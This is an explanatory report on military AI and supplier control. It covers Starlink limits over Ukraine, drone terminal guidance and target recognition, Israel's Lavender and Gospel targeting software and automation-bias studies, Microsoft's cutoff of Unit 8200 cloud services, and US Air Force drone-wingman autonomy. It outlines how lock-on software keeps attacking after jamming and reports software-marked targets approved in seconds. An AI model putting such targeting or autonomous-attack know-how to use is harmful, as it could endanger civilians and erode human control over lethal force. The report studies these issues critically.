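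Musk's later explanation does not fit the facts well, because it concerns commercial Starlink and the drones that crashed were using Starshield. Two Ukrainian advisers told CNN that commercial Starlink could not have supported such missions, partly because of its speed limits. The Economist adds that in Ukraine the two services differ mainly in branding, since both use the same satellites and receivers. SpaceX runs that network, so its staff almost certainly made the change, whoever asked for it. Reuters' sources and The Economist's could both be right if someone in the White House made the request without a formal order, but neither publication names such a person.

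SpaceX restored normal speeds on 24 October. In early November the limit returned over Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, and Zelenskyy said it also affected the whole front line. UNN's *SpaceX denied changes following reports of a new Starshield outage for Ukraine* (2026) reported that SpaceX told Axios nothing had changed, but The Economist found the limit still in place later that month. If The Economist's source is right about the non-compliance notice, the contract gave the Pentagon a way to get service back in October but did not prevent a second restriction within weeks.

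Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. Their letter, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators in Calling for Department of Defense Inspector* (2026), said that Ukraine's arrangement had included unlimited speeds. The inspector general replied that the Air Force was better placed to answer, according to EconoTimes' *Pentagon Watchdog Says Air Force Is Better Placed to Address Ukraine Inquiry* (2026). Congressman Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, warned that his committee could not approve money for government systems that the government did not fully control, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026).

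Himes's demand would protect the United States from a supplier that acts alone. It would do little for Ukraine if the order really came from the White House, because full government control would make such an order easier to carry out. An ally like Ukraine has to worry about both the supplier and the US government, and a contract between those two does not commit either of them to the ally.

### How a drone finishes the attack without its operator

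Pilots fly most of Ukraine's small attack drones by ordinary radio rather than through an onboard satellite terminal, often wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies until the drone can no longer pick out the commands or the pilot loses the picture. The link is most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres, because troops place jammers near likely targets and because trees, buildings and hills block the signal as the drone descends.

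Terminal guidance is software that takes over for this last stretch. A typical attack on a vehicle goes like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches the video for a target.
2. The pilot places a marker on the vehicle and locks on.
3. The software stores the pattern of pixels under the marker, finds the same pattern in each new frame and steers towards it.
4. Jamming or terrain cuts the link, and the pilot's screen goes blank.
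5. The drone flies on and hits the vehicle, or misses if the software has lost the pattern.

The human decision comes at the second step, when a person selects an individual vehicle. The Pentagon would therefore class this drone as semi-autonomous, even though no one controls it when it strikes.

Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* describes software that flies the drone for the final 100 to 1,000 metres, and some systems can lock on from two kilometres. A drone travelling at 100 km/h covers 100 metres in less than four seconds, one kilometre in 36 seconds and two kilometres in 72. If a bus pulls up beside the target vehicle in that time and the link is dead, nobody can call off the attack. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, so the law does not obviously forbid this. A longer lock-on range protects better against jamming, but the pilot has to decide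 earlier, when the target is a smaller patch of pixels.

### Hit rates and numbers

The most widely quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who works at CSIS. She reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, an army that needed five to ten drones per hit would need fewer than two.

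In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Bondar also writes that guidance makes success three to four times more likely. The two claims agree only if unaided pilots hit about 20% of the time. If they hit only 10% of the time, the improvement would be at least sevenfold. The gain probably varies a great deal, because Bondar writes that manual control fails through poor skills as well as jamming. An expert pilot facing little jamming would gain much less than a novice facing heavy jamming.

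These rates measure precision in Suchman's sense, not whether the pilot marked the right thing.

AI-guided drones were still rare when Bondar wrote. She put the number at about 10,000, or 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases, though she cautioned that the real total might be much higher. The government had published no target, but she estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million by Breaking Defense's calculation. Production has grown since then, and one Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, has reportedly delivered more than 50,000 lock-on modules to frontline units.

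### Do any of these drones choose their own targets?

Tracking a vehicle that a pilot has marked is easier than recognising one, which requires software to match the camera image against examples of tanks, lorries and guns. Bondar reports that the range of recognition software has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. The software can offer the pilot a suggestion to accept or reject.

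A drone that can recognise and track a tank has most of what it needs to attack one without a pilot choosing the target. Engineers could remove the step in which the pilot confirms the target, and someone examining the wreckage might not be able to tell whether they had. Claims that a drone did or did not choose its own target are therefore hard to check.

There is some evidence that drones have found and attacked targets without human help. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had done this on a small scale, though a manufacturer has an interest in making its product sound advanced. But Bondar, who interviewed people across the Ukrainian defence sector, said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine. Hers is the better evidence about ordinary practice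 in early 2025, but she could have missed a few trials, and her statement is now almost two years old. Ukraine's long-term aim is clearer. According to CSIS, it wants eventually to replace soldiers in direct combat with autonomous systems.

Recognition models constantly need new images from the battlefield because Russian troops change their camouflage and decoys. This need may be a bigger obstacle to self-guiding drones than any rule. Ukraine collects such images and has begun to offer other countries access to them.

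### Battlefield data and the models trained on it

On 12 March 2026 Fedorov announced that Ukraine would let allies and companies train AI models on its battlefield data. The collection holds millions of video frames from tens of thousands of flights, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). People have marked and named the objects in these frames so that models can learn to recognise them. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* describes the scheme as open to eligible allies and meant for semi-autonomous weapons.

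Fedorov said that partners would train their models on a Ukrainian platform that doesn't give them access to sensitive data, as Engadget's *Ukraine allows allies to train AI models on its battlefield data* reported. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, see this as strategic leverage for a country that depends heavily on others. A company that wants future images has to stay on good terms with Kyiv, which gives Ukraine bargaining power that it lacks with SpaceX.

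Who owns the trained models is less clear. Even if Ukraine keeps the footage, a model trained on it retains what it learned after leaving the platform. If the company owns the model, it can sell it to other armies and charge Ukraine for updates. If Ukraine owns the model or holds a permanent licence, Ukrainian engineers could keep it running after a dispute with the company, provided they also have the code and the skills. A partner's contract would need to cover rights to the model as well as access to the data.

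Ukrainian decisions about what to label also affect other people's weapons, because a model may never learn to recognise what the annotators left out. Ukraine collected much of its footage among fields and tree lines, so an army that used the model in a crowded city would have to test it again there.

### Does necessity decide how much control people keep?

Many people conclude from Ukraine that the demands of combat will decide how much control humans keep over weapons. They argue that drones miss when jamming breaks the link to the pilot, and that an army short of soldiers needs its drones to hit, so a rule requiring live control until impact would only make it lose battles. Bondar's figures support this argument for the last seconds of flight, because the pilot cannot control the drone once the link is gone.

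Armies can also counter jamming by improving the link between pilot and drone. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but it preserves more human control than a radio link does. Starlink also preserves human control, as long as SpaceX and Washington allow its use. After the October limits, Ukrainian drone officers said they were shifting to backup systems, mainly signal relays, according to UNIAN's *Маск перекладає провину*. Armies have to counter jamming, but cost, range and supply influence whether they do it with more autonomy or a better link.

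Policy decisions can also create a need for drones that guide themselves. The drones that crashed on 14 October did so because someone in Washington or at SpaceX had decided to limit their speed, not because of Russian jamming. ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu" Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* reports that Kyiv responded partly by testing its own guidance system and developing satellites. A supplier that restricts a link to keep its product out of attacks may therefore encourage its customer to build weapons that need no link and give a human operator less control.

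The argument from necessity is most persuasive for interceptors. Russia now sends jet-powered drones at Ukrainian cities, and a pilot has very little time to catch one. The target carries no people, like the missiles that Phalanx shoots down, although falling wreckage can kill someone. The argument is less persuasive for a drone that attacks lorries near a village, because its pilot can often study the road on video before locking on, and the lorry may have civilians in it. Jamming is a reason to let software steer that drone through its last kilometre, but not to let it pick the lorry.

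## Israel's targeting software and Microsoft's withdrawal of service

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israeli officers reportedly approved air strikes on people whom software had marked as militants, sometimes after about 20 seconds of review. A person formally made each decision, so the software counts as decision support. The military stored intelligence on Microsoft's servers in Europe, and in September 2025 the company cut off part of that service.

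### What officers said about Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published their accounts in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024). The officers said that Lavender searched for members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones.

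Another intelligence officer told the Associated Press that Lavender scored people from 0 to 100 according to how likely they were to be militants. Its inputs included family connections, the earlier detention of relatives, and intercepted phone calls, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Mistranslated calls and faulty personal data could therefore distort a score. The Lieber Institute says Lavender may also have used face recognition, in which case a false match could put the wrong person on the list.

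Someone has to choose the score above which a person counts as a target. A lower threshold marks more militants, but also more people who resemble them in the data. One officer told Abraham that the number of people marked kept changing with the army's definition of a Hamas operative, and that a broad definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers. At one point Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people.

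Abraham's sources put the error rate at about 10%. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were listed by mistake. The real number could be higher or lower, because what counts as an error depends on the same shifting definition of an operative.

The officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war they could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone. One described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male.

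A companion program called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly alerted operators when a marked man went home. Strikes often followed at night, when his family was there, and sometimes he had left before the bomb fell. According to a summary on Nordot, the officers also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior member, and as many as 100 for a commander. People chose those limits, which made any mistake by the software deadlier because a man wrongly marked could die with everyone in his house.

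The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings rather than people as targets. +972 reported that it generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation. Much less is public about its inputs and mistakes.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description. They told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". They denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and said that their directives require analysts to examine every target independently. According to UPI (2024), a spokesman said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve each target. In a separate statement, the IDF said that Lavender and the Gospel help analysts find relevant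 intelligence, and called it "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to attack unlawfully.

Some of this fits what the officers said. Rules can require an independent check that busy officers skip. And UPI pointed out that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed members is in effect a list of potential targets.

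The accounts conflict on whether software estimates who is a militant. The officers are more convincing because several of them told two separate news organisations that people were scored or marked. But the officers are anonymous, so their accounts are hard to check.

The figure of 20 seconds is less certain because it describes one officer's habit rather than an average for the army. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a paper on another subject, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They cite a Washington Post investigation and attribute the strikes to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept, but they do not pursue the point. If they are right, the important human decision was the choice of confidence threshold, and the commanders who chose it are the people to question.

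### Does a quick approval count as control?

In 20 seconds, an officer can notice that Lavender has marked a woman or a child, but cannot find out whether a man it has marked belongs to Hamas. A policeman marked by mistake would pass the officer's check because he is male.

Roff and Moyes would not count such an approval as meaningful control, because they require accurate information about the target and its surroundings. Ekelhof's work suggests a better defence, since her F-16 pilot also knew very little about the compound he bombed and relied on planners' analysis. But those planners had studied that particular compound, while if Abraham's sources are right, often nobody had studied the particular man. The army had accepted a general error rate and applied it to thousands of people, which gave it some control over the method but very little over each attack.

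A shortage of time does not fully excuse this. Approving 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours, or 37 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. Israel may have needed those analysts elsewhere, and an hour might not resolve a hard case. Still, analysts do not have to decide within seconds about a suspected militant asleep at home, as Patriot crews did about a missile.

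RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that if the reviews were as hurried as reported, the likely causes were automation bias, pressure to produce many targets, and tired analysts. Only automation bias is about how people respond to machines, and researchers have begun to measure it in military settings.

### Experiments on automation bias

The largest such study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

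In most rounds, participants then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

Overall, people changed their answer 23% of the time. After AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they gain more. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

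These results reflect willingness to take advice as well as bias, because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the machine well. Kahn and colleagues looked at errors more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

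Of all the rounds analysed, including those in which the AI was right, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as tested and 4.6% when it was described as untested. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

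The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is doubtful. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Keeping a correct answer in those rounds would count as rejecting advice. For the same reason, the 8% and 18% probably understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer.

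*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much bleaker result. In the study, 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online, none recruited as soldiers, carried out a simulated drone mission. They saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, and its advice was random.

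When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A humanoid robot that talked changed people's minds only slightly more often than a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box.

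The two tasks probably differ most in what people could check. West Point's cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory and were unsure of their first answers. (Holbrook and colleagues also counted only cases of disagreement, which raises their figure.) An officer who approves a name without opening the intelligence behind it is closer to Holbrook's participants. The officer may be in a worse position than they were, because people in all three studies formed their own judgment before they received the machine's answer.

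Training like West Point's might therefore help officers who have evidence in front of them and time to read it, but it would help much less if their superiors had told them they could skip it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that when an organisation instructs staff, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with the operator's psychology.

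### Project Nimbus

The Decoder reports that Palantir, which has worked with Israel's defence ministry since 2024, says the Israeli targeting systems are independent of its technology and existed before that partnership. The better-documented role of American companies is to supply storage, computing and general AI services such as translation.

Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract with Google and Amazon, is meant to move the data of Israeli government agencies, including the security services, to the companies' clouds. *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services* (Biddle, 2024) reports that the defence ministry and the military are both customers. The contract initially runs for seven years and can be extended.

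In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents that included a final version of the contract. Their report, republished by The Wire, describes two unusual terms. Google and Amazon may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service, and they must secretly alert Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data. Slashdot's *Israel Demanded Google and Amazon Use Secret 'Wink' To Sidestep Legal Orders* (2025) reports that both companies deny evading any legal obligation.

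The first term goes further than "all lawful uses", which leaves a supplier free to object that a particular use is illegal. Under Nimbus, as reported, the supplier cannot act on its published rules at all. Ukraine's experience with Starlink shows why a government would want such a term. But a supplier that discovers an abuse then has no way to stop it without a court order or a breach of contract.

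### The phone calls on Microsoft's servers

Microsoft is not part of Nimbus. It sold cloud services to Israel's defence ministry on its ordinary terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

In late 2021 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency. Sariel wanted to move large amounts of secret intelligence to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, published on 6 August 2025, Nadella supported a plan to give the unit a separate area within Azure. From 2022 the unit reportedly used this area to store recordings of millions of mobile phone calls a day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

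The Guardian drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence, according to TRT World. According to the documents, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were held in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to identify targets and prepare air strikes in Gaza.

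How much Microsoft knew is disputed. The company says nobody told Nadella what kind of data Unit 8200 meant to store. But +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Microsoft engineers worked directly with the unit and that some had served in it. The documents suggest that engineers understood the data would include raw intelligence and audio files.

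### What Microsoft could and could not see

In May 2025, after complaints from employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review. On 25 September, the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

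The evidence for that decision was narrow. Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, explained that investigators had used the company's own business records and had not opened the customer's files. Together with the May statement, his message shows where the company's view ended:

| Information | Could Microsoft examine it? |
|---|---|
| Its own accounts, contracts, emails and messages | Yes, and this is what the second review used |
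| How much storage the ministry used, where, and which AI services it bought | Yes, from the same records |
| The files that the ministry stored on Azure | It chose not to, citing customers' privacy |
| Microsoft software on the ministry's own servers | No |
| Work on other companies' clouds, including Nimbus | No |

The May finding of "no evidence" was therefore weak reassurance, because most of the evidence would have been in places where Microsoft could not or would not look. The company learned about one of its customers from the Guardian, and Smith acknowledged this limit when he thanked the newspaper, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

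Microsoft's promise not to read customers' files is valuable because hospitals, banks and opposition parties use the same cloud, and few of them would want the company to search their data whenever someone made an accusation. But a supplier that keeps this promise can enforce its rules only against misuse that shows up in bills, staff emails or the press.

### Why surveillance and not targeting

Microsoft's terms also forbid customers from using its cloud and AI services "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals". The Guardian's sources had linked the stored calls to air strikes, but Smith did not mention targeting in his message and justified the shutdown entirely by the rule against mass surveillance of civilians.

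Microsoft has not explained this choice, but one likely reason is the evidence available to it. A surveillance agency's huge store of audio files is itself a sign of mass surveillance, and the purchase of that storage appears in the supplier's accounts. To connect Azure to a particular death, investigators would have had to follow a phone call from the archive into a target file and then to an approved strike. Most of that evidence would be in files Microsoft would not open or on systems it did not run.

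The rule on surveillance is also easier for a company to apply. Microsoft can refuse to support mass surveillance of civilians anywhere, whatever the reason. But armies can lawfully harm people in war, so a company that sells to them cannot treat every death as a breach of its terms. It would have to judge which attacks were lawful without seeing the intelligence behind them. Legal and regulatory risk in Europe may also have influenced Microsoft's decision. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that the military's use of the servers created such a risk for the company, according to The Decoder.

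### What happened to the data, and to Microsoft's business in Israel

The shutdown probably came too late to affect the archive. Unit 8200 appears to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report in August, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services, according to Guardian reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. If the data went to Amazon under Nimbus, and the leaked terms are accurate, Amazon could not cut off the service for the reason Microsoft did.

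Human Rights Watch (2025) called Microsoft's decision "an important first step" and asked it to review all its business with Israeli authorities. Microsoft kept most of that business, including its cybersecurity work. As with Google and Maven, the customer could turn to other suppliers, so the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

In May 2026 Globes reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after an internal investigation into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several managers responsible for governance also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the subsidiary.

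In June Microsoft closed its inquiry with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, further reviews when circumstances change, more guidance for staff, and a channel through which employees can report misuse anonymously. It also said it would review how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. This review may be important because an employee with a clearance can learn what a military customer is doing and be forbidden by law to tell the company, so headquarters may know less about the customer's activities than its engineers do.

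These measures did not satisfy every employee. In July the Israeli news site ynet reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to use their power as the people who build Microsoft's technology.

According to Globes, the defence ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software. Its technology units have already moved much of their cloud work to Google and Amazon.

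## The US Air Force's drone wingmen: separating the aircraft from its autonomy software

Israel's defence ministry could move data from Microsoft to another cloud within weeks. An air force can't change the software inside a combat aircraft so easily, because the company that built the aircraft usually also controls its software. The US Air Force is trying to avoid this dependence with a new fleet of armed drones. It buys the aircraft and the software that directs their missions from different companies, and it owns the technical standard that connects the two.

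Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-22 and F-35. Their possible jobs include attacking aircraft and ground targets, electronic warfare and gathering intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). They should also give an enemy many more targets to deal with and perhaps waste missiles on. The Air Force plans for about 1,000, a number it first reached by assigning two drones to each of 500 advanced fighters.

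### What the pilot orders and what the software decides

Fighter pilots are too busy flying their own aircraft to steer a drone by hand. They will instead give it broad orders, and mission autonomy software on the drone will work out how to follow them.

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A, the prototype of one of the drones, in this way. The software turned the pilot's orders into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

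A Navy demonstration gives a clearer idea of what such an order might be. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, describes a simulated F/A-18 that directed two real target drones to defend particular patrol areas. The drones ran Shield AI's Hivemind software and responded without anyone steering them when simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter those areas. Hivemind can also steer around restricted zones and react to unforeseen situations, according to Airforce Technology's *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider*.

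This gives the software a lot of discretion. When a pilot orders a drone to defend an area, the software decides which intruder the drone turns towards first and how close it flies to a border. Those choices can put people in danger before anyone considers firing a missile.

### Who decides to fire

In 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. In its announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and says that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". The announcement also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that the drones can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

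The two statements are compatible if the pilot picks an enemy aircraft and authorises the shot, and the drone then gets into position and launches at the right moment. They are harder to reconcile if the "parameters" can be an area and a type of aircraft, because the software would then choose the individual target. That would make the drone an autonomous weapon, which would need the Pentagon's senior review unless an exemption or waiver applied. The Air Force calls the drones "semi-autonomous", so it probably means that the pilot chooses the target.

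The same announcement promises that the operator keeps command of the drone "at all times", but jamming could make that impossible. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference and lost communications among the conditions that the Air Force still has to test. Programming the drone to hold its fire whenever it lost contact would keep the promise about weapons, but it would make the drone much less useful in the heavily defended airspace where the Air Force wants to use it. Jamming may therefore put commanders under pressure to loosen that rule, as it has in Ukraine.

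### The June 2026 contracts

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics, the maker of the Predator and Reaper drones, and Anduril, a defence company founded in 2017. Together they are to deliver at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. General Atomics will build the FQ-42A and Anduril the FQ-44A. (Prototypes have a Y in front of these names.)

The prices are classified. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that officials say each drone costs less than a third as much as an F-35, or under about $30 million. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) gives an estimate of $4.5 billion for the first 150, which equals the full $30 million per drone, so the real figure may be lower. The Air Force has requested $996.5 million to start buying them in 2027, enough for about 33 at $30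 million each.

The Air Force is running a separate competition for the software. Six companies have six-year contracts that let them compete for orders: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Shield AI and RTX's Collins Aerospace. Only Anduril, Shield AI and Collins are receiving money for the first six-month phase, which should end in mid-December. The Air Force will then keep one or two of them for another six months and choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

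The Air Force will still be able to replace the winner. It can order licences from any of the six companies, and it plans a large fly-off after three years to decide whether to switch, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). It will also pay the full licence fee only if the software gives operators what they need, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

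Anduril builds one of the aircraft and is also competing to supply the software for the whole first batch. If it wins, General Atomics will have to build a drone that flies missions using a rival's software.

### The interface that the government owns

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is the standard that connects aircraft and software. It separates two kinds of software, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025). The aircraft's maker supplies the flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, and a software company supplies the mission autonomy, which handles tactics.

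When an operator orders a take-off, the mission software interprets the order and passes it through the standard interface to the flight software, which carries it out. To change supplier, engineers load another company's mission software, which uses the same interface. The aircraft's maker doesn't have to redesign its part, so it has less power to delay the change or charge heavily for it.

The government owns the connection between the drones and their autonomy software. This is an important difference from Maven, where other companies' models plug into a platform that Palantir owns. The government published the standard for the connection in July (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*), so companies outside the six can also build software to fit it.

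Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a government page, claims that engineers can move software between aircraft "in hours rather than months". Ben Bradley of Shield AI said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* that fitting the company's software to a new aircraft takes weeks. Both claims could be true if the hours refer to software that engineers have already adapted to that aircraft.

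### What the flight tests have shown

In February 2026 Collins's program, Sidekick, flew the General Atomics prototype for more than four hours while a person on the ground gave it commands. Later that month Anduril's prototype switched software in mid-air. Hivemind completed a series of test tasks, then Anduril's own program, Lattice, took over and repeated them before landing, according to the company's account in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (2026). Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, confirmed the switch.

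The flight is good evidence that the interface works, but the tasks were basic. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is working out how to use the drones, compared the software with a student pilot who has to show they can stay in their airspace and avoid other aircraft. Two programs that pass that test can still behave very differently against an enemy. Harder trials were to follow, including the drones' first large exercise, Emerald Flag, which Trevithick (2026) reported in September in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*.

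The February flights also covered only three of the six possible pairings of the two aircraft with the three funded programs. Open Arsenal states that Hivemind and Sidekick have each flown both companies' prototypes. But Bradley says Shield AI flew Anduril's drone and used the General Atomics one only in simulation, because there was not enough time to flight-test everything. His account is more convincing because his company would gain from claiming more. The confusion may have arisen because Hivemind had already flown an older General Atomics drone.

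In April a General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after take-off because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the software and resumed flights in May. The autopilot appears to be part of the software that the aircraft's maker supplies, so a different mission program would probably not have prevented the crash. The Air Force still depends on each maker for that software.

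### The argument for decision sovereignty

The Air Force mainly presents replaceable software as a way to get better products sooner and for less money. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) makes a more ambitious case for it, arguing that a state can keep a person in the loop and still lose control of its decisions, because a supplier's model determines which options that person sees.

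Suppose a commander asks a model for ways to stop an enemy convoy. Its maker trained it not to discuss one method, and it ranks the others by its maker's defaults. Although the commander chooses freely from the list, the maker has decided which methods it could include.

Wei and Shu describe five ways a supplier can acquire this influence, none of which requires bad intentions. The three familiar ones are usage restrictions, updates and the power to withdraw the service. A supplier can also withhold information that the military would need to explain a refusal. Finally, staff may slowly adjust their expectations to whatever the model does well, much as Bode and Watts think practice lowered the standard of human control in air defence.

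Their remedy is a system in which commercial models only analyse, and the state owns everything that decides how to use the analysis:

1. The system labels incoming data with its source and reliability.
2. One or more commercial models produce summaries, warnings or options in a common format.
3. State-owned software decides which model gets each task and what takes over if one fails.
4. State-owned rules and human reviewers check the results.
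5. An authorised person approves any action that matters. No model can trigger an attack directly.
6. Logs record the model, its version, the rules and the human decisions, so that investigators can reconstruct events and engineers can return to an earlier version.

They propose that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

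Wei and Shu did no experiments. They base the design on a method called the Energetic Paradigm, whose workings they keep secret, and Shu gives his affiliation as an institute of the same name. Nobody outside can check that method. The public design can still be judged on its own merits, and the drone programme is a useful comparison because it already puts part of the idea into practice:

| What the state should control | How far the drone programme goes |
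|---|---|
| Policy: which outputs may inform which actions | The Air Force promises that software will not decide to release a weapon |
| Routing: which model does a task, and what replaces it | Anduril switched programs in flight, but only in a test |
| Versions: when to upgrade, freeze or go back | The Air Force can license another company's program; its rights to keep an old version are unclear |
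| Constraints: refusals and limits on use | Pilots set the orders, but suppliers build the software that interprets them |
| Audit: records that explain what happened | Tools for reviewing flights are still in development |
| Action: final approval | The Air Force promises that a human operator will decide on each weapon release |

### What replaceable software does not solve

The programme is weakest on constraints, and Wei and Shu's design also has a gap there. State-owned software can block a bad recommendation, but it can't supply a good one that the model never made, and a rule can't protect a bus that the model never detected. Running a second company's model alongside the first might reveal what the first missed, unless both companies trained on similar images.

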